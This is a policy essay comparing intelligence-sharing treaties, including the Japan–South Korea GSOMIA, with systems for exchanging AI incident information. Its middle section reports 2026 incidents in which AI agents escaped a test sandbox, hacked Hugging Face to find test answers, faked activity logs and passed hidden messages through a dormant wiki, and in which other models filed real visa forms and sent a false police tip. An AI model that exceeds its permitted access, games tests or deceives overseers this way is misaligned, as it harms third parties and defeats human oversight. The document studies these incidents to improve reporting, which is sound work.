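# Intelligence-Sharing Pacts Between Uneasy Allies as Models for Exchanging AI Incident Information

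## What secret-sharing agreements contain, and why partners still hold back

Intelligence-sharing agreements set the terms on which governments give each other secret information, including who may read it, what the readers may do with it and how either side may end the exchange. States make them with close allies, with partners they only half trust and occasionally with adversaries. They now matter for artificial intelligence because AI incidents (events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction caused harm or breached security) cross borders and company lines. After an incident such as the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the parties with the most reason to warn each other may be commercial rivals or rival governments, and each has something to lose by talking. The rules that wary states use to exchange secrets might also work for sharing incident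 reports and AI safety test results, depending on what those rules do and how much of the partners' reluctance they leave in place.

### Protecting secrets and trading them

People use "intelligence-sharing pact" for two different things. One is an information-security agreement, a treaty that sets how each side will protect the other's classified information, usually without obliging either to share any. A recent example is Canada's treaty with South Korea, the Government of Canada's *Protection of Military and Defence Classified Information* (2026). The two governments signed it in February 2026, and it took effect that June. Under its second article, neither side has to provide anything. A similar treaty with Ukraine, the Government of Canada's *Agreement Between Canada and Ukraine on the Mutual Protection of Classified Information* (2026), took effect in April.

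Intelligence liaison is the regular exchange of intelligence between two states' services, often on terms the public never sees. American agencies normally put each relationship into a memorandum of understanding or some other written agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States Foreign Intelligence Relationships*, an overview for the US Congress. The services trade anything from raw data to finished assessments, and some partners also contribute in other ways, such as hosting American listening equipment. The United States gets early warning of attacks, coverage of places where it has few sources, and a second source for checking the first. Most of the partners are allies. The United States has also exchanged intelligence with adversaries, but only on narrow matters of shared interest, and the Congressional Research Service treats those cases as exceptions.

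So an information-security agreement can be in full force while the partners share almost nothing under it. Its terms address what can go wrong after one partner shares a secret with another.

### The standard clauses

The clauses differ little from one agreement to the next. The American Institute in Taiwan does the work of an embassy, since Washington has no formal diplomatic relations there. It posted an agreement with its Taiwanese counterpart whose core is four short items (AIT, 2016). The recipient may not release the information to third parties without written consent, must protect it as well as the sender does, may not use it for any purpose other than the one it was shared for, and must respect patents and other private rights in it. The two bodies were able to agree on these terms although neither is formally a government. The Canadian–Korean treaty has 21 articles, but most of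 them elaborate the same few ideas.

Partners need to agree early on how their classification labels correspond, because one ministry's "secret" might get the treatment that another gives to routine papers. The treaty therefore pairs South Korea's three military grades with Canada's Top Secret, Secret and Confidential. A second table matches the same Korean grades to Protected C, B and A, the Canadian labels for sensitive material that falls outside national security. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Protection of Classified Military Information*, the 2016 pact between Japan and South Korea, the highest pairing is Secret, so the pact provides no way to send anything graded higher.

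Classification labels do little good if the recipient doesn't store the material securely, so the agreements also require equivalent protection. Under the AIT text, the recipient must protect information as carefully as the sender does. Canada and South Korea instead agreed that each would give the other's secrets at least the protection it gives its own at the same level. This standard is easier to administer, but a state that is careless with its own secrets can comply while being just as careless with its partner's. A separate article limits access, regardless of rank, to people who need the information for their duties, have had a security briefing and, where the material requires it, hold the right clearance.

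Information can also do harm when the recipient stores it securely. A partner might use a report sent to help it defend against missiles in a trade negotiation or a criminal trial, which the sender never wanted. The recipient may therefore use the information only for the purpose it was sent for, unless the sender agrees otherwise in writing, and the sender can add further limits.

A state may also hold back because it trusts a partner but doesn't know whom that partner trusts. Under the third-party rule, the recipient may not pass information to anyone else without the consent of the state that supplied it. Agreements differ on who counts as "anyone else". In the Canadian–Korean treaty, a person who holds a security clearance from either government is not a third party. Overheid.nl's *Security Implementing Arrangement for Operations* (1990), a Dutch defence arrangement, is much stricter.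 For material graded Confidential or above, its ban covers any official, contractor or other person with a third country's citizenship, and every international organisation. One drawback of the rule is that a recipient who learns from a shared report that a neighbour is in danger must ask the sender before warning the neighbour.

The third-party rule is part of a wider principle called originator control, under which the sender keeps the right to decide who sees its information and how they use it. The Canadian treaty sets out this principle across several articles. The recipient may not lower a document's secrecy grade, declassify it, copy it or translate it without the sender's written consent, and must destroy or return it when the sender asks. The sender gets these vetoes because it cannot take back the information itself once it has shared it.

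Security inspections give a sender a partial way to check that the recipient follows these rules. Canada and South Korea "may jointly decide" on reciprocal visits to see how well the protections work. Japan and South Korea went further and gave each other's security representatives a right to visit, after consultation. Inspectors can look at safes, registers and computer accreditation, but they are unlikely to find out whether an official described a report to a third country in conversation.

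If a secret may have leaked, the recipient must tell the sender immediately, investigate, and report its findings and the steps it has taken to prevent another leak. The sender needs to know quickly so it can pull out an exposed agent or change a compromised method. Requiring a report even when a leak is only suspected is sensible, but the duty falls on the party with the most reason to be embarrassed.

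Either government can end the Canadian–Korean treaty by written notice, and the treaty lapses six months after the other side receives it. The delay gives a government that acted in anger time to reconsider. But the notice period applies only to ending the treaty. Since neither side has to share any information, either can stop at any time, without notice, and leave the treaty in force. The treaty has no clause on such suspensions, so it doesn't specify who may call one, how long it may last or what would end it.

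Shared information stays protected after an agreement ends. Otherwise, a prudent government would start holding back reports at the first sign of a quarrel, because ending the agreement would remove protection from everything it had already sent. The clause lets a state share with a partner it expects to fall out with, at least if it believes the partner will keep its word afterwards.

The Canadian and Korean governments are to settle any dispute over their treaty by consulting each other. The treaty provides for no court, arbitrator or fine. A government that catches its partner breaking the treaty can complain or stop sending information.

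### How partners cheat, and why it is hard to prove

*Defection and Hierarchy in International Intelligence Sharing*, by the political scientist James Igoe Walsh, describes how each side can cheat. A sender can alter or invent intelligence, withhold what it knows, or claim better sources than it has. A recipient can pass a secret on deliberately, or leak it unintentionally when someone with access works for another state. Bad intelligence can harm a recipient far more than the loss of whatever it gave in return. The Congressional Research Service describes a foreign source whose fabricated reports about Iraqi weapons were among the reasons the Bush administration cited for invading Iraq in 2003.

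In trade or arms control, states deal with cheating by monitoring each other and damaging the reputation of whoever breaks the rules. Walsh argues that secrecy hinders both. A government cannot search its partner's files to learn what the partner left out. If it suspects cheating, it can hardly say so publicly, because the accusation would expose the intelligence at stake. Specialisation makes the problem worse. When one state supplies satellite pictures and the other runs agents, the pair gets more for its money, but each loses much of its intelligence if the other stops sharing.

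Walsh listed five precautions. Partners can stick to topics on which their interests agree, and specify exactly what they will exchange. He thought they also need some hierarchy, in which a dominant state monitors the junior partner, punishes it for cheating, and may even reorganise its security services. The junior partner accepts this because it gets aid, protection or intelligence it could not collect alone. Walsh found such a hierarchy in US dealings with West Germany in the early Cold War and, more surprisingly, with Britain.

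Bock's doctoral dissertation, *Bilateral Intelligence Cooperation*, tested whether hierarchy between partners explains deeper sharing and found little support for this in either of its two cases. The idea that states share more deeply when they recognise each other as democracies did better. This disagreement may matter little for the most important AI exchanges, because neither Washington nor Beijing would accept the junior role, they do not recognise each other as democracies, and a leading AI company would not let a competitor supervise its security team. Still, scholars have been too pessimistic before. In *Sharing Secrets*, Fägersten (2010) noted that the literature considered intelligence cooperation among many states unlikely, given low gains and high risks, yet such cooperation existed and seemed to be growing.

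Part of the explanation is that liaison is a form of barter in which partners can exchange intelligence for other things. Walsh writes that Britain kept sending intelligence to the Americans after the Second World War partly because it hoped for help with atomic weapons. Sims (2006), in *Foreign Intelligence Liaison*, warned that relationships involving political or military deals are difficult to manage, and urged Washington to invest in its own sources so that it would not depend too heavily on such relationships. She also noted that a service can share a secret assessment without revealing its source. Sources are the most valuable and most perishable secrets, so she recommended guarding them more tightly in order to share assessments more widely. On this view, much of what partners hold back is withheld out of ordinary prudence, not to cheat.

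### A repeated exchange in numbers

Don Munton and Karima Fredj applied game theory to intelligence cooperation in a 2013 article. The much smaller game here is only an illustration with invented numbers, but it shows which quantities determine whether stopping sending information is enough of a penalty when it is the only one available.

Two parties meet in round after round. In each round, each of them holds one report that the other would like to have. A report is worth *b* to the receiver. Sending it costs the sender

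*c* = *d* + *qL*,

where *d* is the cost of preparing and handling the report, *q* is the chance that it leaks, and *L* is the sender's loss if it does. When both share, each ends the round with *b* − *c*. If one shares and the other keeps quiet, the quiet one gets *b* and the other is down by *c*. Played once, the game ends in silence, because withholding saves *c* whatever the other side does.

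Repetition changes this. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a party gives to the next round compared with the present one. Sharing for ever is then worth (*b* − *c*)(1 + *w* + *w*² + …), which comes to (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*). A party that cheats collects *b* once. If its partner then cuts it off for good, it gets nothing more. Sharing can hold when

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) ≥ *b*, which simplifies to *w* ≥ *c*/*b*.

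If *b* = 10, *d* = 1, *q* = 0.1 and *L* = 30, the cost of a report is 1 + 3 = 4, and each party must give the next round a weight of at least 0.4. Halving the chance of a leak lowers the cost to 2.5 and the threshold to 0.25. If the chance rises to 0.3, the cost reaches 10, and no amount of patience makes sharing worthwhile. Security clauses lower *q*, so they can make sharing worthwhile even for parties who care rather little about the future. But if the extra clearances and couriers that halve the leak rate add 1.5 to the handling cost, *c* returns to 4 and the parties gain nothing. Even above the threshold, two parties will both stay silent if each expects the other to.

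Political risk can be represented by *r*, the chance in each round that the relationship breaks down for reasons unrelated to the exchange. The next round then counts for only *w*(1 − *r*), and the condition becomes *w*(1 − *r*) ≥ *c*/*b*. A party with *w* = 0.5 will keep sharing as long as the risk of a break is no more than 20% a round. If the leak rate is halved at no extra handling cost, it can tolerate a risk of 50%. Good information security can therefore help sharing withstand bad politics. But political risk can also undermine sharing before any break occurs, because a partner who expects one has a reason to cheat now.

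Sharing is harder to sustain when one party gains less than the other, because each has its own threshold and both must be met. If one party values the reports it receives at only 5, it must give the future a weight of at least 0.8, however keen the other is. If it values them at 3, less than the 4 it gives up for each report it sends, it will not share at all. Barter can make sharing possible in this case. Suppose the keener party adds aid worth 3 in every round, and cuts it off along with the reports if the other cheats. The reluctant party then receives 6 a round for its 4, so its threshold is 4/6, or about 0.67. The keener party gives up 7 to get 10, so its threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.7. Both parties must now care about the future much more than equal partners would.

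The calculation so far assumes that cheating is always detected. In practice, a partner that sends nothing may have nothing to report or may be withholding something, and the two look the same from outside. Suppose the other side recognises a withheld report only with probability *m*. Withholding still saves *c*, but it now endangers future sharing only some of the time, so the threshold becomes *c*/(*c* + *m*(*b* − *c*)). At *m* = 1 this is the earlier 0.4. It rises to 0.57 if half of all withheld reports are detected and to 0.87 if one in ten is. Punishing every silence would end honest partnerships too. If an honest party has nothing to report in one round out of four and its partner breaks off at the first silence, the partnership has a 25% chance of ending in each round without anyone having cheated. Cooperation is even harder to sustain when incidents are rare, because a party that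 seldom receives reports has less to lose from being cut off.

*National Responses to Transnational Terrorism* (Jensen, 2012) reaches a related result with a formal model. Two countries face the same terrorist threat, gather intelligence separately, and then decide how much to spend on defence. They would overspend even if both knew everything, and keeping their intelligence to themselves often makes them overspend more. If each can share intelligence in a form the other can verify, there is an equilibrium in which they share all of it. That result depends heavily on verification. A routine message that there is nothing to report would help a little, since a partner that wants to withhold must then tell a lie that somebody may later discover. But real verification means opening the files, which can reveal the sources.

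### Letting an outside body keep the secret

In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma. A state or company has information about whether someone has broken an international rule. Revealing it would help expose the violator or clear the holder's own name, but it would also let others change their behaviour in ways that hurt the holder. Carnegie and Carson call these harms adaptation costs. When Germany released drone photographs during the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders learned what the drones could see, and went back to destroy the mass graves and scatter the evidence. Companies face the same problem with competitors. In a dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding subsidies, South Korea refused to provide its shipyards' input costs, saying rivals might profit from them. The EU could not tell whether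 that was the real reason or a way to hide wrongdoing.

Partners could share a sanitised report, which leaves out details that would expose sources, methods or trade secrets. Carnegie and Carson are less hopeful about this remedy than Sims. They argue that those details are often what makes a report useful, and that a bare conclusion from a party with a stake in the matter looks like an assertion without evidence. The two positions are partly compatible, because an old ally can act on an assessment without the details if it has seen earlier ones turn out right. Rivals have no such record to rely on, so they most need to see the details, though they are also the least likely to get them.

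Carnegie and Carson propose an international organisation that takes in sensitive material under strict rules of access, has its own experts check it, and publishes only the conclusions. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted procedures of this kind, after which American officials handed over intelligence that helped to indict Slobodan Milošević. The best statistical evidence comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Carnegie and Carson (2019) found in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that when the agency got better at protecting intelligence, states gave it more, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. An official at one organisation told them that its members expect a few states with a reputation for cyber espionage to get into some of its systems. They still consider the organisation useful because it keeps everyone else out,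 which lowers *q* in the game without bringing it to zero.

Even an agency that protects secrets receives only the information its members choose to share. The United States is the atomic agency's most generous supplier of intelligence, and the agency has scrutinized Iran more closely than American partners such as Pakistan. Carnegie and Carson's theory also applies better to a government that has discovered a dangerous flaw in another country's model than to a company whose own model has broken out of a test environment, because the company would be incriminating itself. A promise of confidentiality makes such a report less risky, but the company would still need some reason to send it, such as a legal duty or the expectation of equally frank reports from its competitors.

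## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: who was told what, and when

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to get an accurate measurement. Without being told to, AI agents (models that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps) got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI had no clear legal duty in the United States to report this, but it publicly disclosed its agents' role five days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

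### How the news travelled

*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent had accessed some internal datasets and service credentials, and that the company had informed law enforcement. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions but did not know which model the agent used.

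OpenAI employees began to see signs of the escape over the weekend of 18–19 July, according to Reuters reporting that Forlini relays. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents ran on several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. The company wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. That may be true, but if Reuters has the dates right, the discovery came after Hugging Face's announcement. A week later OpenAI added that the agents had also used accounts on four other services, whose owners it was still notifying.

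European Commission officials told Foo (2026) on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had by then found incidents of its own, had each informed the Commission before disclosing their incidents publicly. The officials did not say how long before.

It is harder to establish what the US government knew. Reuters reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, which declined to comment to Forlini. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, but gave no dates. By 10 August OpenAI was also sharing lessons about safe testing with the American and British government institutes that evaluate AI models, according to its representative at a hearing of California legislators, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee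 on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow of the California governor's Office of Emergency Services acknowledged that the incidents had come to light through voluntary public disclosure, not through any reporting duty. Anthropic's witness, Kyla Guru, said that news of the breach had led the company to review about 141,000 of its own test logs. It found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations, and it disclosed them on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's statement. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety information, yet a public statement prompted the search. The search is the episode's best evidence that sharing works, because one developer's report led a competitor to find incidents it had missed.

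### What there was to share

An incident produces several kinds of information, held by different parties and useful for different lengths of time. The time limits in this table are judgements based on the case, not legal requirements.

| Information | Who holds it first | Who needs it | How soon | Harm from a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Victim or developer, whichever notices | The other of the two; anyone else at risk | Hours | Little, if it leaves out details |
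| Technical cause | Developer, victim, maker of any flawed software | The software's maker, then its other users | Hours for the maker; after a repair for the rest | Attackers can use the flaw |
| Affected parties | Developer, from its agents' logs | Each affected party; police | Hours to days | Exposes weak points and customers |
| Model details | Developer | Investigators, regulators, government institutes | Days to weeks | Gives rivals trade secrets |
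| Fixes | Whoever made them | Developers running similar tests | As soon as they work | Shows what others have yet to repair |
| Evaluation results (what tests found about a model's dangerous abilities, behaviour or safeguards) | Developer and outside testers | Government institutes; developers of similar models | Before the next comparable test or release | Reveals dangerous abilities; may spoil the test |
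| Near misses (events that could have become incidents) | Developer, often alone | Other developers; rule-makers | Weeks, or sooner if the danger persists | Invites lawsuits; reveals weak safeguards |

In July, Hugging Face knew that someone was attacking it, but OpenAI had the records showing whose agents they were. A notification channel, a standing line with named contacts for passing on such news quickly, might have brought this information together sooner. OpenAI did worse with Australia. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that after the company discovered that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

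Information about the technical cause was shared more effectively. OpenAI privately reported a previously unknown flaw to the maker of the affected software, which has since fixed it. Security researchers have long handled flaws this way, and doing so requires no treaty.

The victim's own records were also sensitive because they held stolen credentials and working attack commands. Hugging Face first tried to analyse them with American models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of that material. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, so the records never left its own systems. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) argued from this that a ban on Chinese models would have weakened an American company's defence. The episode also shows that an attack on one American company by another's agents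 can involve China, and Washington agreed an AI incident channel with China only in September.

OpenAI kept something close to the intelligence pacts' originator control over details of its models and their behaviour. It let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the aftermath. Their findings are valuable but don't establish what OpenAI knew beforehand. The company acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May. If that was a near miss, warning other developers then might have prompted the log searches two months earlier.

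### The duties that applied in July

In July 2025, only China and the EU had incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's mandate took effect in January 2026. The United States still has no federal law that clearly requires a company to report an escape.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The Hugging Face breach arguably caused none of these. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches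 as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that it is not binding.

The deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, which gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If the five days ran from the weekend of 18–19 July, OpenAI's notice to the Commission was probably on time. The incident may also fall outside Article 55, according to the same article, because the duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, came out that month, so the Act may still cover part of the incident. Lawyers also dispute whether the Act's research exemption covers this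 kind of testing.

California's SB 53 gives frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Snow told the August hearing that the breach did not meet the threshold. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for LawAI, a legal research institute. Three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, with bodily injury as the minimum. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

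KQED's reporters thought the exclusion for tests settled the matter. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. They were also unsure in July whether the agents had deceived anyone. METR reported in late August that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue than it was when Snow spoke. Proving a materially higher risk of catastrophe is still difficult. A regulator would need a full investigation to decide whether the law required the company to send a report.

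Even a report that the law requires can contain little detail. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, lists its contents as the nature of the incident, its date and whether it involved the use of a frontier model. The state keeps these reports out of public records but may share them with the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. An intelligence service bound by the third-party rule would have to ask the sender before sharing them. Developers must also send the office quarterly summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Arnold and Llerena warn that duties tied to assessments can give companies a reason to assess less, unless the law sets a minimum standard.

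New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois do not take effect until the start of 2027. Both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but keep essentially California's definition of a reportable incident, so an escape like OpenAI's might still not qualify.

### Proposals for wider duties

Arnold and Llerena would require a report whenever an event is likely to change how the government or the public understands the risks, even if nobody has been hurt. They would extend the duty to unreleased models and give agencies the power to investigate. They think most events, including ones like this breach, do not need rapid reporting, and that a short notice could come first where a full report would interfere with repairs. That seems right for the full report, but it is too slow for the alert, since the owners of the four other accounts could not protect themselves until somebody told them.

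Arnold and Llerena also want information to be shared across borders. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and EU member states exchange confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. This arrangement resembles the information-security agreements governments use for military secrets. They think the United States would gain from such an arrangement, though some American state laws restrict what even a state agency may share from companies' assessments of their internal AI use.

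GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from an AI governance think tank, puts more weight on investigation. It criticises the EU for not requiring an independent inquiry or that the lessons be routinely shared with other developers. It recommends both, along with mandatory reports of near misses and rules on which data developers must preserve. It also proposes more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its operator, which could have spared Hugging Face days of not knowing who had attacked it. Finally, GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

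California's officials have defended the law against similar criticism. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every security breach to the state. The governor's office replied that its drafters had designed it to be updated. Snow said the state was still evaluating the thresholds. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed a stricter bill in 2024, have called for SB 53 to be strengthened, and the company says the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to PYMNTS. Guru also questioned the thresholds, because one of the models in Anthropic's three cases was not a frontier model.

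### Washington's response in October

In October Anthropic disclosed another set of unintended actions. In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department site. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself had reported the episode to the government.

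The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded by demanding immediate disclosure of such incidents and quick repair of any harm, according to Hoefer. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, it asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process through which companies would tell the government about hacks and similar events.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary practices a day later for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents, jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). Their definition of a "super intelligence control incident" avoids much of the difficulty in the state laws. It covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise the controls its operator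 has set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. It applies even if nobody outside the company is affected, but not if an outsider tricked the agent into the action.

The Hugging Face breach would meet this definition without any need to argue about deaths, damage or deception. The agencies also define near misses and offer channels for reporting both kinds of event to them. They ask companies to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, and find the root cause before restarting a system. This guidance covers much of what GovAI and LawAI wanted to know, but companies can decline to follow it.

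A company also cannot disclose something it has not noticed. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, so most of the delay came before the company knew about the tip. OpenAI's agents used a dormant German wiki to pass messages to one another for two months, until outside researchers found them.

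Hoefer raises a different problem. A candid report sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. The Commission's template for incident reports states that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless face scrutiny over incidents they reported. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites Euronews as reporting that the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 6 December Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies and might open formal proceedings that month or in January. Fines can reach 3% of annual turnover. A fine for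 what the companies disclosed would give other developers a reason to disclose less, unlike a fine for withholding information, which would give them a reason to disclose more.

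## Japan and South Korea: a pact nearly ended over a trade dispute

Japan and South Korea are both within range of North Korea's missiles and rely on the United States for protection. But Japan ruled Korea as a colony from 1910 to 1945, and the two countries still disagree over what Japan owes the victims. In August 2019 South Korea gave notice that it would end their General Security of Military Information Agreement (GSOMIA), the treaty that protects the military secrets they exchange. The dispute was over export controls and wartime forced labour, and South Korea's stated reasons did not include a leak or any misuse of those secrets. The case is therefore a good test of whether an exchange can survive political trouble unrelated to its contents.

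### The failed signing of 2012 and the route through Washington

The two defence ministers discussed an agreement in January 2011, according to a chronology by NLI Research Institute, a Japanese think tank. In June 2012 the South Korean government submitted a text to its cabinet, but President Lee Myung-bak then postponed it. Yang, in *Defense Committee Chairman Min Hong-cheol*, writes that the government had pushed for the pact in secret and the signing fell through on the day of the ceremony, once the secrecy was revealed. Many South Koreans opposed giving military information directly to Japan, and the secrecy must have made them more suspicious.

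The United States wanted its allies Japan and South Korea to work together, so it offered to act as an intermediary. The resulting *Trilateral Information Sharing Arrangement* (2014) has nine short paragraphs. Officials of the three countries' defense ministries signed it on three different days in late December.

Suppose Japan has a satellite picture of a North Korean launch site. Its defence ministry gives the picture to the Pentagon under a 2007 US–Japanese security agreement and says it is meant for South Korea. The Pentagon assigns the equivalent American classification and passes the picture on under a 1987 US–South Korean agreement. South Korean reports reach Japan the same way. Each ally therefore makes its promises, including the third-party rule, to the United States, and neither has to rely directly on a promise from the other.

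The arrangement covers only North Korea's nuclear and missile threats and is not legally binding. A ministry can leave by telling the other two. The ministries "intend" to give written notice in advance, but the text sets no notice period. Information already shared stays protected under the two older treaties. The ministries also agreed to publish the whole text, a sensible precaution after the events of 2012.

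### What the 2016 treaty provides

By November 2016 the South Korean government, now under President Park Geun-hye, was ready to try again. NK News' *S.Korea, Japan sign provisional intelligence-sharing agreement* reports that negotiators held a third round of talks in Tokyo on 14 November, and that opposition parties in Seoul planned a motion to dismiss the defence minister over the pact. The two governments signed the pact on 23 November, and it took effect the same day.

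The pact covers "any defense-related information" that either side classifies, according to the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It can therefore also protect reports about Chinese or Russian forces, which the 2014 arrangement cannot. Like the Canadian–Korean treaty, it does not require either side to provide information.

In December 2018 Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of aiming its fire-control radar at a Japanese patrol plane. South Korea denied it and said the ship had been rescuing a North Korean boat. To settle the question, the two militaries would have had to exchange radar frequency data. Kim Bo-eun (2019) reported in the Korea Times that the pact was proving useless for this. It could have protected the data, but it didn't require either side to share it.

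The treaty lasts one year and renews automatically unless either government gives written notice, 90 days ahead, that it intends to end it. Each term ends in late November, so the deadline for notice is in late August. The one-year term is unusual. South Korea's other agreements of this kind run for five years or have no stated term, according to Yang in *Korea-Japan Summit... Tense Anticipation Over GSOMIA Normalization*. The short term may have reassured South Koreans who disliked the pact, but it also gave them a date each year on which to demand its end.

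The duty to protect information continues during a dispute and, as in the Canadian–Korean treaty, after the pact ends. Like that treaty, the pact has no clause on suspending the exchange. It also has no clause on suspending a notice of termination.

### What each side had, and how often they shared it

South Korea is closer to the launch sites and better placed to detect a missile as it takes off. Japan is sometimes closer to where the missiles come down, so it can collect more data on the later part of the flight. Zhao (2019), in *Why You Should Care Whether Japan and South Korea Keep Sharing Intel*, adds that South Korea has rich human sources, while Japan has advanced sensors in space and some of the region's best equipment for detecting submarines. Each could fill gaps in the other's intelligence that would have been slow and expensive to fill alone.

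They did not do so very often. Yang's *Military Information Exchange Between Korea and Japan via GSOMIA* gives figures from the South Korean military for three periods. The monthly rates below are calculated from those figures.

| Period | Route | Exchanges | Per month | North Korean tests and other provocations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 – November 2016 | Through Washington | 17 | about 0.7 | 19 |
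| November 2016 – October 2019 | Direct, under GSOMIA | 29 | about 0.8 | 26 |
| May – November 2022 | Direct, under GSOMIA | 11 | about 1.7 | more than 20 |

Yang treats the 2022 figure as a decline, although the monthly rate was double the earlier one. North Korea was also far more active, and exchanges per provocation fell by about half. The counts don't measure the value of the exchanges, and one timely warning about a submarine could be worth more than all the rest. The counts also have a gap from late 2019, when the pact's future was in doubt. In August 2020, the chairman of the South Korean parliament's defence committee said that exchanges were continuing but that the ministry could not disclose the number.

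Officials and analysts disagreed about the value of the exchanges. Zhao called the arrangement largely successful and noted that the two countries had shared information about North Korea's short-range missile tests in 2019. *Resetting Ties Between Japan and South Korea After the GSOMIA Extension* (Uchimura and Kim, 2019) reports that South Korea's defence minister, Jeong Kyeong-doo, said they had rarely exchanged information, and then only after a threat had appeared. Jeong was by then defending a decision to leave the pact. The day before Seoul announced that decision, he had praised the pact's "strategic value", according to *Internal discord deepens over GSOMIA nullification* (Lee, 2019).

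The figures partly support Jeong's later view. They also help explain why Seoul chose to use the pact against Japan, because ending an exchange that happens less than once a month has few immediate drawbacks.

### The notice of August 2019

The dispute started in 2018, when South Korea's Supreme Court allowed Koreans to seek compensation from Japanese companies that had forced them to work during the Second World War. Seoul also closed a Japanese-funded foundation for women whom Japanese troops had forced into sexual slavery. In July 2019 Japan tightened export controls on three materials that South Korea's high-tech manufacturers need, and in August it decided to remove South Korea from its "whitelist" of trusted trading partners. South Korea took Japan off its own list, as Snyder relates in *Why the Japan-South Korea Dispute Just Got Worse*. On 22 August Seoul announced that it would leave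 the pact, and it notified Japan the next day, just before the deadline.

The South Korean government argued that Japan itself had made trade a matter of security. Kim You-geun, a deputy director of the National Security Office, said that losing whitelist status had caused a "grave change" in security cooperation, and that exchanging sensitive military information with Japan was no longer in the national interest, according to DW's *South Korea scraps intelligence sharing with Japan* (2019). Jeong had told parliament earlier that month that the government originally meant to renew the pact, but was reconsidering because Japan had linked its export curbs to security. The argument has some force, because South Koreans could reasonably question sharing military secrets with Japan if Japan did not trust their country with industrial chemicals.

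The South Korean public was also alarmed. According to NLI Research Institute, South Korea's trade equalled 68.8% of its GDP in 2017, against 28.1% for Japan, and semiconductors made up about a fifth of its exports. Restrictions on chip materials therefore threatened the whole economy, and ending the pact was a visible response.

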